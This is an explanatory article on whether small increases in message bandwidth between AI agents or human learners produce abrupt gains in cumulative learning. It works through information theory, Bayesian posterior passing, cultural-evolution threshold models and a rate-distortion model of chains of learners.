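# Message bandwidth and collective learning in groups of AI agents: do small increases produce abrupt gains?

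## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

In a group that learns together, message bandwidth is how much one member can tell another. Models of human culture suggest that a small increase in bandwidth can produce a large increase in what a population learns over many generations. AI systems now also work in groups and send one another messages. The question is whether letting each system tell the next slightly more produces a small gain in what the group learns or an abrupt one.

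Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built a concrete version of the situation. Eight AI agents take turns at a small text game without being told its rules. Each agent plays once and then writes a note of at most 300 characters, which is all its successor receives. Suppose the limit rises to 330 characters. The few extra words might help the eighth agent only slightly. They could matter much more if, at 300 characters, each note leaves out about as much inherited knowledge as its writer has added, so that the chain makes no progress however many agents join it. If each note at 330 characters leaves out a little less than its writer adds, the extra 30 characters allow knowledge to grow from agent to agent.

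### AI agents and how they communicate

A language model is a program that reads text and produces more text, one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. An agent, in the sense of Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, is a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". It reads a task, calls a tool such as a web search, reads the result and chooses its next step, until it stops. (Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models.)

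An agent can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A new agent also starts without anything an earlier one has seen. Anthropic wrote in a blog post, quoted by VentureBeat, that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". So what one agent learns reaches another only if it is passed on.

The simplest way for one agent to pass information to another is a written note. Liu calls it a handoff when one agent continues another's work from such a note instead of from the full record. Summaries serve a similar purpose in a hierarchy. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent splits a question among subagents, which search separately and return only condensed findings. A long-running agent may also summarise its own history when its context window fills up, then continue from that summary much as a new agent would.

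Tool outputs pass information less directly. One agent edits a file or runs a test, and another later reads the file or the test result without being sent a message. In Anthropic's design for long programming jobs, as VentureBeat describes it, a coding agent makes some progress in each session and leaves files and other artifacts for the next. Shared memory is a store that several agents can read and write. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a manual for its programming agent, describes teams with a common task list and, for each member, a mailbox file that the others write to. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory of files that persist between sessions.

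Nearly all of this traffic is text. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of the alternatives, explains that the sender usually turns its internal state into tokens, which the receiver converts into an internal state of its own. Some newer systems skip the text and transmit internal states directly.

### Bits, entropy and channel rate

Characters and tokens measure how long a message is, while information theory uses bits to measure how much the receiver learns from it. One bit is the amount learned from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

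Suppose that one of four buttons opens a door, and that each is equally likely to be the right one. Two yes-or-no questions are enough to find it: is it in the left pair, and is it the outer button of its pair? The uncertainty is therefore 2 bits. The general measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where X is the unknown thing and p(x) is the probability of each value it might have. For the four buttons this gives −4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = 2.

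An agent that has found the button leaves a one-word note for its successor, "left" or "right", naming the pair. Two candidates remain, so the successor's entropy falls from 2 bits to 1. The reduction, 1 bit, is the mutual information between what the sender knows and what the receiver reads:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains on average once the receiver has the message Y.

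If the successor misreads the word one time in ten, it can no longer be sure even of the pair. The probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 leave it with an extra uncertainty of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The note then conveys only 0.53 bits, so a 10% error rate removes almost half the information. At a 50% error rate, the mutual information would be zero, even though the note would be just as long. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses this noisy yes-or-no channel as a deliberately simplified model of a message between AI agents, in which the error rate depends on the message's length in tokens.

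*Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman, 2025) defines the channel rate as the mutual information between the sender's belief and the receiver's resulting belief. The rate counts all bits equally, but some matter more than others. For example, confusing two harmless buttons is a smaller mistake than confusing the right button with one that ends the game. The paper therefore pairs the rate with distortion, which measures how much useful information the received version has lost.

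### Beliefs as counts

Bayesian inference gives the word "belief" an exact meaning. Take a coin with an unknown chance θ of landing heads. Before any toss, a learner assigns some plausibility to every possible value of θ, and this assignment is its prior. After some tosses it reweights each value by how well that value predicted the tosses. The result is its posterior. In symbols,

p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) × p(θ),

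where ∝ means "is proportional to".

For coins, the calculation is just counting. A learner that finds every θ equally plausible starts as if it had seen one head and one tail, written (1, 1). Each real head adds one to the first number, and each real tail adds one to the second. After 7 heads and 3 tails, the belief is (8, 4), and the average estimate of θ is 8/12, about 0.67. The belief (80, 40) gives the same estimate with far more confidence, so ten more tosses would move it much less.

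### Iterated learning, cumulative learning and posterior passing

In iterated learning, learners form a chain, and each learns at least partly from what the previous one produced. The term describes this procedure, whatever its outcome. *Cultural evolution with sparse testimony* (Whalen, Maurits and colleagues, 2014) recounts Griffiths and Kalish's discouraging result that if learners receive only their predecessors' output, with no fresh evidence from the world, the population's beliefs in the long run match the learners' priors.

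Cumulative learning is the favourable outcome, in which each generation builds on what earlier ones found, so the group learns more than any one member could alone. In *Cumulative Culture*, Derex (2026) describes the human form as the gradual build-up of innovations into technologies that nobody could have invented alone. Derex adds that the process can reverse, and populations sometimes lose skills they once had.

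Beppu and Griffiths (2009), in *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet*, asked what learners must pass down a chain for knowledge to accumulate. In posterior passing, the arrangement that transmits the most information, each learner passes its entire posterior to the next, which uses it as a prior. With the coin, the first learner passes on (8, 4). The second tosses the same coin ten times, sees 6 heads and 4 tails, and arrives at (14, 8). A single learner who saw all twenty tosses, 13 heads and 7 tails, would also have gone from (1, 1) to (14, 8).

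The agreement is general. If d₁ and d₂ are the evidence that the two learners see, and the tosses do not influence one another, then

p(θ | d₁, d₂) ∝ p(d₂ | θ) × p(d₁ | θ) × p(θ),

and the last two factors are, up to a constant, the first learner's posterior. So a chain that passes exact posteriors learns as much as one learner who saw all the evidence. Eight learners with ten tosses each finish with a belief that rests on eighty tosses. And because growing evidence leads a Bayesian learner towards the truth, as long as its prior does not rule the truth out, a long enough chain gets there however little each member sees for itself.

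Beppu and Griffiths compare this with a chain that passes examples. The teacher picks one hypothesis from its posterior and generates data from it, and the pupil mixes these data with its own observations without telling the two apart. A teacher at (8, 4), for example, might pick θ = 0.7 and pass on ten invented tosses. Whalen and colleagues report that learners at the end of such a chain did no better than a learner with only its own observations. Part of the reason may be that the pupil gives ten invented tosses the same weight whether the teacher has seen ten real tosses or ten thousand. Human participants learning a mathematical function showed the same contrast. Groups whose members passed on examples did no better than single learners, while groups whose members passed on their whole theory eventually found the function.

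*Cultural Ratcheting Results Primarily from Semantic Compression* (Bryson, 2010) disputes the claim that knowledge cannot accumulate unless learners communicate beliefs about hypotheses. Bryson argued that if this were true, nobody could explain how people first acquired the ability to communicate such beliefs. The objection seems fair, but it doesn't affect the coin arithmetic, because passing exact posteriors is sufficient for cumulative learning, whether or not it is necessary.

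Most real messages carry less than a full posterior but more than a few undifferentiated examples. Whalen and colleagues tested one such case, in which a learner passes on its best answer without indicating how sure it is. They recruited 927 people online to sort eight blocks into two kinds. Each participant saw two, four or six of the blocks on an unreliable detector and received the previous participant's complete sorting. That sorting holds at most 8 bits, one per block, whereas a posterior assigns a probability to every possible sorting. In the model of this task, accuracy improved for a few generations and then levelled off, sometimes short of the correct answer. The human chains also improved, but only to a limited extent in most conditions.

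### Three meanings of "abrupt"

Learning starts to accumulate somewhere between a chain that passes on nothing useful and a chain that passes on everything. Researchers use words such as "abrupt" and "dramatic" for quite different ways this can happen.

A true threshold is a critical value at which long-run behaviour changes in kind. Suppose that a group's stock of useful facts multiplies by a factor r in every generation, and that r rises with bandwidth. The stock shrinks towards zero if r is below 1 and grows if r is above 1. Over a hundred generations, a stock of 100 facts shrinks to about 13 at r = 0.98 and grows to about 724 at r = 1.02. After eight generations, the stocks are still about 85 and 117, so a real threshold may be hard to detect in a short chain of generations.

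On a steep curve, a small change in bandwidth has a large effect even though there is no critical value. If each handoff preserves a given fact with probability f, the fact survives the seven handoffs of an eight-agent chain with probability f⁷. Raising f from 0.8 to 0.9 raises the probability of survival from 21% to 48%, and the gain comes entirely from compounding. Prystawski and colleagues, whose model limits posterior passing to a few bits, describe the relationship they found as "smooth, yet non-linear".

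A scoring rule can also produce a sudden jump in scores when the underlying knowledge grows steadily. Liu's games typically have six hidden facts. If the notes gained one fact with each equal increase in the length limit, a score with one point per fact would rise in even steps, while a pass-or-fail score that requires all six facts would stay at zero through the first five increases and jump to 100% at the sixth.

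### Three meanings of "bandwidth"

"Bandwidth" is just as loose. It can mean the amount of information in each message. *TeamGym* (2026), a test environment in which AI agents with different pieces of information make team decisions, varies this by limiting messages to 32, 64, 128 or 256 tokens. Such a limit caps the information in a message but doesn't fix the amount, as the misread note about the buttons showed.

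Bandwidth can also mean the number of messages. Two agents that exchange ten short notes may tell each other as much as two that exchange one long note, and they can ask questions between notes.

Bandwidth can also mean the number of links between agents. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) represents the links as a set of ordered pairs of agents, sender first. Eight agents that work in turn, each writing to the next, have 7 links. If every agent can write to every other, there are 8 × 7 = 56. An agent's communication degree is the number of other agents it exchanges results with, which is 7 in the fully connected group.

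*Decoupling Communication from Policy* (2026), a study of agents that learn by trial and error and send one another lists of numbers, combines all three quantities in one budget:

σ × k × d ≤ β,

where σ is the share of possible links in use, k is the number of rounds of messages, d is the length of each list and β is the budget. With β = 1 and lists of a single number, a group can use half of its links for two rounds or all of them for one.

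## Why might slightly better copying make human culture accumulate?

The idea that a little more communication could transform what a group learns comes from research on animals and early humans. Many animals learn from one another. Young black rats learn from their mothers how to strip pine cones, and some chimpanzee populations have traditions that others lack. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) cites 39 of these chimpanzee traditions, including ways of using tools and of grooming. But animal traditions rarely seem to build on one another, whereas people have gone from making stone flakes to building particle accelerators.

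The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared human culture to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns forwards but cannot slip back. Someone improves a tool, others copy the improved version, and someone later improves it further. Tomasello argued that imitation, teaching and language let people copy accurately enough to preserve each improvement.

Researchers disagree about whether cumulative culture required a new mental ability or only better transmission. Tomasello's team gave cognitive tests to 105 children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans, according to The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* The children did better only at social learning, and Tomasello concluded that humans are not generally smarter. Derex reports that some researchers still consider causal reasoning essential because a learner who understands why a tool works can predict which changes will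 improve it. Others reply that people can improve a technology without understanding it, by copying whoever does best.

In *Imitation explains the propagation, not the stability of animal culture*, Claidière and Sperber (2009) reviewed experiments with chimpanzees and other animals and concluded that imitation is too inaccurate to keep a tradition stable. Whether they are right depends on how accurate copying has to be for a tradition to last.

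### The simplest fidelity threshold

Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, calculated what it takes for a skill to survive. Suppose that a share x of the adults in a large population can crack nuts with a stone. Each youngster watches n adults picked at random and copies the skill from an adult who has it with probability p, the fidelity of copying. (More bandwidth can raise p, for instance when a teacher adds words to a demonstration, but the two are not the same thing.) A single attempt works with probability px, since the adult must have the skill and the copying must succeed. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − px)ⁿ, so the share in the next generation is

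x′ = 1 − (1 − px)ⁿ.

When the skill is rare, hardly any youngster watches two skilled adults, and the formula reduces to x′ ≈ npx. Each skilled adult has n pupils on average, and a share p of them learn the skill, so each adult leaves np skilled successors. If np is above 1, the skill spreads until many pupils are learning it from more than one adult, which slows the growth and finally stops it. Enquist and colleagues prove that np > 1 is the exact condition for the skill to persist. When it holds, the share of people with the skill settles at the same nonzero level from any nonzero start. Otherwise the share falls to zero.

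With two models per learner, the critical fidelity is therefore 0.5. Multiplying out the formula gives x′ = 2px − p²x², and setting x′ equal to x gives the long-run share, (2p − 1)/p². The table shows this share for four values of p. It also shows the share after eight generations if everyone starts with the skill, and the share if 1% of the learners who fail to copy the skill discover it for themselves.

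| Fidelity p (two models) | Long-run share | Share after eight generations | Long-run share with 1% rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0% | 27% | 15% |
| 0.51 | 8% | 33% | 22% |
| 0.55 | 33% | 45% | 38% |
| 0.60 | 56% | 59% | 58% |

The long-run share has a true threshold, where it starts to climb from zero without a jump. At first it rises by about eight percentage points for each point of fidelity. The threshold isn't visible after eight generations, when the skill is still declining in all four populations. A 1% chance of rediscovery removes the threshold and leaves a steep curve.

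With a single model, the condition becomes p > 1, which no learner can meet, hence the paper's title. At a fidelity of 0.9, only 12% of a population that began with the skill still has it after twenty generations. Repeated lessons from the same adult slow the decline but cannot stop it, because an adult who lacks the skill cannot teach it. Even birdsong, which Enquist and colleagues rank among the most faithful forms of animal transmission, has an error rate of 15–25% per generation. Having many models makes up for poor copying. With ten, a fidelity of 0.23 keeps the skill in 90% of the population. So even if imitation is as inaccurate as Claidière and Sperber argue, a tradition could last if each learner watches enough others.

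In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates every skill. Enquist and colleagues computed how long skills last among 30, 50 and 100 individuals who each learned from two others. A small increase in copying fidelity turned short-lived skills into "virtually immortal" ones, and the change was sharper in larger populations. People can improve a skill only while it survives, so Enquist and colleagues saw this result as a step missing from Tomasello's argument, a reason why fidelity should produce a ratchet.

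When each AI agent in a chain reads one predecessor's note, as in Liu's games, n = 1. Such a chain will eventually lose any particular fact unless a later agent finds it again. Its total knowledge can still grow if agents add facts faster than they lose them, but working out whether it does requires a model of many skills at once.

### Fidelity against invention and recombination

Lewis and Laland simulated a group's whole repertoire of skills. The group starts with two of ten possible basic skills. At each step it invents another basic skill, combines two skills it already has, modifies one, or loses one. Less useful skills are more likely to disappear. A combination is about as useful as the better of its two parts, and a modified skill is about as useful as the original, with a little random variation in both cases.

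Lewis and Laland used the chance of losing a skill to represent copying fidelity, because skills last longer when people copy them more accurately. They varied this chance from 0.2 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1. They also varied the chances of invention, combination and modification, keeping the sum of all four chances at 1, and ran ten groups for 5,000 steps at each setting. They then scored each group's culture on a combined measure of the number, complexity and usefulness of its skills.

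The loss rate mattered most, accounting on its own for 75% of the variation in the score. Combination accounted for 30% and modification for about 10%, while the invention of basic skills had no significant effect. The percentages overlap because raising one chance lowers the others. The score rose sharply when the loss rate fell from 0.5 to 0.4, which Lewis and Laland describe as a critical threshold.

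Much of that jump follows from how the model's rates add up. A group can invent only ten basic skills, so its repertoire keeps growing in the long run only if combination and modification together outpace loss. That is impossible at a loss rate of 0.5, because the three creative processes share the remaining 0.5 and invention always takes at least 0.1 of it. At a loss rate of 0.4, combination and modification can total as much as 0.5, which exceeds the loss. The threshold is real, and of the same kind as the growth factor of 1 in the stock-of-facts example. But its position depends on how Lewis and Laland set up the model, and it does not indicate how accurately any actual species copies. They note that nobody had measured the fidelity of the different ways of learning from others.

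If the four chances always total 1, less loss automatically means more creation, so the extra creation might explain the result. They therefore also ran simulations in which the rates varied independently. The four strongest effects still involved the loss rate, alone or in interaction with other rates, which supports their main conclusion. The ranking of the creative processes was less robust, since modification now had a larger effect than combination.

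### Why the starting point matters

In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) simulate how brain size, learning habits and knowledge evolve together. The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals and runs for 200,000 generations. A larger brain in itself reduces fitness, but it holds more knowledge, which helps the individual survive. Individuals learn either alone or from others. A social learner acquires on average a fraction τ (the fidelity) of what the individual it copies knows. Results vary, so a few learners surpass the individuals they copied by luck, and later learners can seek them out. Muthukrishna and colleagues call a group's culture cumulative if an individual learning alone would have less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the group's average level of knowledge.

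When everyone began as a social learner, large brains and a reliance on social learning evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying fidelity exceeded about 0.85. When everyone began as a lone learner, which the researchers consider more realistic, the threshold rose to nearly 1. It rose because copying is useless when nobody knows much, so lone learners outcompete copiers unless copying is almost perfect. The researchers concede that their assumptions put social learning at a disadvantage, so they may have exaggerated the effect.

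The 0.85 figure and the 0.5 in the two-model calculation measure different kinds of fidelity, so they aren't competing estimates. The 0.5 refers to the chance of acquiring one skill, and the 0.85 to the fraction of a whole body of knowledge that is passed on. The simulations also covered only fidelities from 0.75 to 1. The more general lesson is that a threshold can depend on history, so the same fidelity can sustain a culture in a population that already shares knowledge but be too low to start one in a population that doesn't.

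### Experiments with people

To locate a threshold, an experiment would need to vary copying fidelity in small steps on either side of the critical value and run for many generations. The best-known experiments with people were designed to answer other questions, and none does both.

Morgan and colleagues (2015) came closest to varying how much a teacher could convey. Participants learned to make Oldowan tools, the simple sharp flakes that early humans struck from stones. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* lists the five conditions and counts six to eight trials in each. Learners worked from finished flakes alone, watched a tutor who did not teach, or received basic visual teaching, teaching with gestures, or teaching with gestures and speech. Performance improved from the poorest condition to the richest, although full language brought no significant further gain.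 According to Nakata and Takezawa (2023), in *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution*, Morgan and colleagues also found that, with teaching, the complexity of the toolmaking held steady over several generations. This is good evidence that richer communication helps. But the five conditions are ranked without a measured distance between them, so even if performance improved suddenly from one to the next, we could not tell whether fidelity had risen a little or a lot.

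Richer teaching does not always help. Nakata and Takezawa recount that teaching made no significant difference when people passed on ways of folding paper aeroplanes, but it improved the baskets that people built from assorted materials to carry rice. Derex also reports that people can improve simple tools over generations by looking only at the finished product, if they can see from it how to make the tool.

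Nakata and Takezawa suggest that the difficulty of the task matters. In their model, simulated learners search a network for rewards, with larger rewards further away, and each round of teaching leaves one less round for exploring. Teaching is far from perfect copying, since only 5.75% of 10,000 pupils reached the end of a five-step path on their first attempt after being guided along it once. More teaching improved results over the generations when the task was too hard for one learner to master in the time available. When the task was easier, the population did better by spending more time on exploration. So more accurate copying can be worth less than the exploration it replaces, and the calculation with np doesn't include this tradeoff.

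In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) studied written messages, the closest human counterpart to notes between AI agents. Eighty people formed ten chains of eight and played ten unfamiliar video games. Each had two lives per game and then wrote a message for the next player. The first generation completed almost 20 levels in total, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more than the one before. The median message grew from two sentences to six. But once the researchers accounted for the kinds of advice in a message, such as how objects behave or which moves to make, its length had no further effect on the next player's success.

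The messages were unusually robust because each player's text box already contained the inherited message. A player who learned nothing could leave the text alone, and chains in which one player failed badly often recovered with the next. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this arrangement is a kind of ratchet, and that people who had to write each message from scratch might not have accumulated knowledge in the same way. They did not vary the length limit or the fidelity, and even if they had, eight generations would be too few to distinguish slow growth from slow decline near a threshold.

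They also compared the chains with people who played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, both reached about the same level after about the same number of lives. This resembles exact posterior passing, where a chain learns as much as one learner who has seen all the evidence. The result means that little was lost in the handoffs, but it doesn't show that the chains learned anything one person couldn't. Researchers disagree about how to make such comparisons. In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) describe the demand that a lone learner get as much time as a whole chain, and doubt that this makes the comparison fair. The lone learner benefits from practice and loses nothing in handoffs, but may get bored.

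In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues changed whom people learned from but not how they communicated. The 3,450 participants formed 20 populations, each lasting 12 generations. Participants had to put six images into a hidden order by comparing two at a time, using as few comparisons as possible. In half of the populations, learners could see the previous generation's scores when choosing whom to learn from, and in the other half they could not.

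Two methods became common. Selection sort runs through a fixed list of 15 comparisons and always succeeds. Gnome sort chooses each comparison based on earlier results and sometimes needs only five, but it is harder to explain and to learn. Only about 35% of the people who learned from a high scorer became high scorers. When scores were hidden, selection sort dominated nine of the ten populations, and the more complex methods often died out. When scores were visible, gnome sort dominated eight of ten. In the last four generations, the average score was 0.51 with visible scores and 0.43 without, compared with 0.33 for the first generation, whose members had worked alone. A follow-up experiment found that demonstrations helped pass on the complex methods more than written descriptions did.

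The formulas of Enquist and colleagues suggest how choosing better teachers could have such an effect. If each learner copies one successful person, and people with the skill are a times as likely to succeed as people without it, the skill persists when a × p exceeds 1. With p = 0.35, a skill that makes success three times as likely would survive, but it would disappear if learners chose whom to copy at random. A group can thus cross a threshold with no change in what any one message conveys. Thompson and colleagues' results fit this account, but they fit a steep curve equally well because the study had only two conditions, scores visible or hidden.

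### Is accumulation what makes human culture special?

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, compared human culture with animal cultures and with epigenetic inheritance and parental effects, two ways in which parents influence offspring without altering the DNA sequence. They concluded that neither cumulative change nor high-fidelity transmission is unique to humans, so neither is likely to explain why humans became so dominant. Humpback whale songs, for example, spread between groups and become more complex over time (ASU News, *What makes human culture unique?*, 2024).

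In their view, human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, whereas the other systems accumulate changes for a while and then run into limits. Human culture "can accumulate but then it never has to stop", Morgan said in a statement republished by SciTechDaily. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) had already treated human culture as an open-ended evolutionary system.

Defenders of the older view can answer that the animal evidence is weak. Lewis and Laland argued in 2012 that a single chimpanzee or crow might have invented even its species' most complex known tools, in which case nothing had accumulated. Derex, writing after Morgan and Feldman, still finds that the animal examples typically lack a sustained increase in complexity. But Derex also attributes part of the disagreement to the lack of an agreed definition of cumulative culture, and takes the proposal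 seriously. Open-ended culture may require further abilities, such as setting new goals, combining ideas and reasoning by analogy.

The objection doesn't change the arithmetic of np, since a skill still has to survive before anyone can improve it, but it weakens the step from better copying to unlimited growth. In Lewis and Laland's simulations with the loss rate fixed at 0.4, groups that mostly invented basic skills reached a plateau, while groups that mostly combined and modified existing skills kept accumulating culture. Better copying kept skills alive in these simulations, but growth could continue indefinitely only because Lewis and Laland assumed that people can always modify a skill once more.

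## What happens when learners can pass on only a few bits?

In the nut-cracking calculation, a youngster either acquires the skill or doesn't. But a message can also convey part of an idea, and information theory can measure how much. *Cultural reinforcement learning* (Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman, 2023) presents an early model of this kind. Simulated learners solve a crafting task one after another, and each passes its beliefs to the next through a channel with a limited rate. Because the channel cannot carry an exact copy, the program approximates the best possible compression. The model reproduced the known benefits of abstraction and of learning from successful predecessors. Its results also suggest that learning only from the successful can do harm when a task requires exploration at the start, presumably because learners that have spent their time exploring have had little success.

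In 2025 the same researchers studied a task small enough for exact calculation. They asked whether the gap between human culture and that of other animals requires a large difference in the ability to communicate, or whether a small difference could produce it over many generations.

### The best use of a limited channel

A sender that cannot pass on everything has to lose something, and rate-distortion theory works out what it should lose. The theory needs a source, which is the probability of each thing x that the sender might want to convey, and a distortion function d(x, x̂), which is the cost of receiving x̂ when the sender meant x. A channel is then a table of probabilities p(x̂ | x). The distortion-rate function gives the lowest average distortion that any channel can achieve at a rate of at most R bits:

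D(R) = min E[d(X, X̂)], subject to I(X; X̂) ≤ R.

Suppose that in the four-button example, pressing a wrong button carries a penalty of 1. With the 1-bit note "left" or "right", the successor presses a wrong button half the time. A better channel with the same rate always names a single button, choosing the right one 81% of the time and each wrong one about 6% of the time. The mutual information is still 1 bit, but the successor now presses a wrong button only 19% of the time.

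The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds such channels. Instead of fixing the rate, it minimises

I(X; X̂) + β × E[d(X, X̂)],

where β sets how much distortion matters compared with rate. (The rate here is in natural logarithms, in which 1 bit is 0.69.) The algorithm starts from a guess at q(x̂), the overall frequency of each output, and then alternates between two steps:

1. It sets p(x̂ | x) proportional to q(x̂) × exp(−β d(x, x̂)), so an output becomes less likely the more distortion it would cause.
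2. It recalculates q(x̂) by averaging the new channel over the source.

Repeating these steps leads to the best channel for the chosen β. With β = 0, the channel for the buttons outputs each one 25% of the time regardless of which is right, at a rate of zero bits. With β = 2.5, it outputs the right button 80% of the time at a rate of 0.97 bits, and with β = 5, 98% of the time at 1.83 bits. Running the algorithm for many values of β traces out the whole tradeoff.

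### A chain that estimates three probabilities

The world in the 2025 model is like a three-sided die whose sides come up with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which the learners don't know. A learner's belief is a Dirichlet distribution, described by three counts, one for each side. The first generation starts at (1, 1, 1), which treats every set of probabilities as equally plausible. Each learner sees one roll and adds 1 to the matching count. A learner in the next generation picks a teacher at random, receives a compressed version of the teacher's counts, uses it as a prior and sees one roll of its own. If the channel were perfect, this would be posterior passing, and twenty generations would accumulate twenty rolls.

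The distortion function compares the belief sent with the belief received. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / q(x)),

which measures how badly q stands in for p. The direction matters. Between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.74 bits one way and 0.53 bits the other. The Jeffreys divergence adds the two, here 1.27 bits, so that neither belief counts as the reference. Prystawski and colleagues apply it to entire beliefs, with an integral in place of the sum. A channel that turned (8, 4) into (80, 40) would therefore cause distortion even though the average estimate stayed the same, because the receiver would be too confident.

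Each of the sender's counts can run from 1 to 21, which allows 21³ = 9,261 different beliefs. The researchers computed the channels as if all of these were equally likely. Identifying one of them exactly would take log₂ 9,261, or about 13.2 bits.

With so few possible beliefs, nobody has to simulate individual learners. A vector b lists the share of learners who hold each belief. A matrix O describes what an observation does, for instance moving 70% of the learners at (1, 1, 1) to (2, 1, 1). Another matrix, C, describes what the channel does. After g generations the shares are

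b_g = O(CO)^(g−1) b₀.

The formula is read from right to left. The first generation observes, and then each later generation receives a message and observes. The results contain no sampling noise, so any bend in the curve comes from the model.

A belief's score is the logarithm of the probability density it assigns to the true probabilities. With natural logarithms, a learner who starts from (1, 1, 1) and sees one roll scores 0.99 on average. If learners passed on their exact beliefs, the score would reach about 2.5 in the twentieth generation.

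### From harm to cumulative learning

The table summarises what Prystawski and colleagues found after twenty generations.

| Channel rate | Result after twenty generations |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | Worse than a lone learner |
| 2–3 bits | Worse than at 0 bits |
| From about 5 bits | Each increase helps, and the curve is steep |
| About 6 or 7 bits | The chain overtakes a lone learner |
| 7.5–10 bits | Many chains get worse for a few generations, recover, then level off |
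| Above 10 bits | Almost as good as exact transmission |

The paper gives two figures for the point at which social learning starts to beat individual learning, "around 6" bits in one passage and "about 7" in another. The researchers say the exact point depends on the task. But a difference of one bit matters on a curve this steep, which goes from the first useful gains to negligible ones in only about four bits, from 5 to 9.

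A smaller version of the task, with a coin and counts of at most 5, shows how the plateaux arise. At an intermediate rate, the best channel transmits some beliefs reliably, such as (1, 4). It almost never transmits (5, 3) accurately, and hardly any message arrives as (5, 5). The researchers call such beliefs "hard to talk about". When new evidence leads a learner to one of these beliefs, its successor receives a vaguer or incorrect one, so the progress is lost.

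The researchers call the curve smooth, and the structure of the model supports them. At any finite β, the exponential in the first step of the algorithm is never zero, so every belief in the channel's repertoire has some chance of arriving, whatever the sender meant. Chains that start from different beliefs therefore gradually forget where they started and settle into the same long-run mixture. As long as the channel changes continuously with the rate, so does that mixture, and no critical rate separates decay from unlimited growth. (Other models of chains do have a true threshold. In one, by Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis (2012), in *On Learning with Finite Memory*, agents can converge on the truth if each sees the decisions of two predecessors, but not if it sees only one.)

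This also qualifies the paper's statement that a fraction of a bit can decide whether knowledge accumulates or reaches a plateau. Every chain with an imperfect channel eventually levels off, and one that is still improving at generation 20 has not yet reached its plateau. The researchers could not follow the chains much further because the counts were capped.

### Why a little communication does harm

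At a rate of zero, the channel delivers the same belief whatever the sender believes. The belief that minimises average distortion is (4, 4, 4), which a learner starting from (1, 1, 1) would reach after seeing each side three times. The receiver therefore starts out fairly confident that all three sides are equally likely, although nobody has seen evidence for that. If it then rolls the most common side, it estimates that side's probability at 5/13, or 0.38. A learner that started from (1, 1, 1) would estimate 0.5, which is closer to the true 0.7. Starting from (4, 4, 4), a learner would need nine rolls to score as well on average as a lone learner does after one, but it gets only one roll before its successor receives (4, 4, 4) again.

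The channel delivers (4, 4, 4) instead of the noncommittal (1, 1, 1) because it was designed for senders who are equally likely to hold any of the 9,261 beliefs, and whose three counts therefore add up to 33 on average. In the actual chain, the counts add up to 4 after the first roll and, even with perfect transmission, to only 23 after the twentieth. Prystawski and colleagues also tried a source that made large counts less likely, with each belief's probability proportional to 1.1 to the power of minus the sum of its counts, and got virtually identical results. This is only partly reassuring, because the counts still add up to about 23 on average under that source, so neither version tests a channel designed for beginners.

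The researchers also mention that limited channels often make beliefs more confident. This is probably why passing on two or three bits is worse than passing on none, since a mistaken belief can reach the next learner with more weight than the evidence supports.

The world also affects whether the default belief does harm. The next table compares a lone learner with one who receives (4, 4, 4), each after one roll. The scores come from the Dirichlet formula.

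| True probabilities | Lone learner | Learner who receives (4, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.79 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.99 | −0.38 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.40 | −5.46 |

The researchers ran their model on all three worlds and found the same pattern. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the harm disappears and chains beat lone learners even at very low rates, because the channel happens to push beliefs close to the truth. With 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the harm is much greater. If every set of probabilities is equally plausible, roughly a third of them are close enough to equal for the default belief to help. In another variant, where each learner saw two rolls and the chains lasted ten generations, learning was faster but little else changed.

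### What if receivers can discount a message?

Learners in the model must take whatever they receive as their prior, at full strength. The researchers acknowledge that real organisms would probably learn alone if communication made things worse. If learners in the model could ignore their messages, no chain would have to score below 0.99, and the curve would stay flat up to 6 or 7 bits and then climb. It would bend sharply where social learning starts to do better than learning alone, but it would not jump, because the two ways of learning score the same at that point.

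Between 7.5 and 10 bits, however, many chains get worse before they get better. Learners in the early generations of these chains would do better alone, but if they all ignored their messages, the chain would keep restarting and later generations would never get the gains. Learners who each do what is best for themselves might therefore need a higher rate before they start to build on one another's knowledge.

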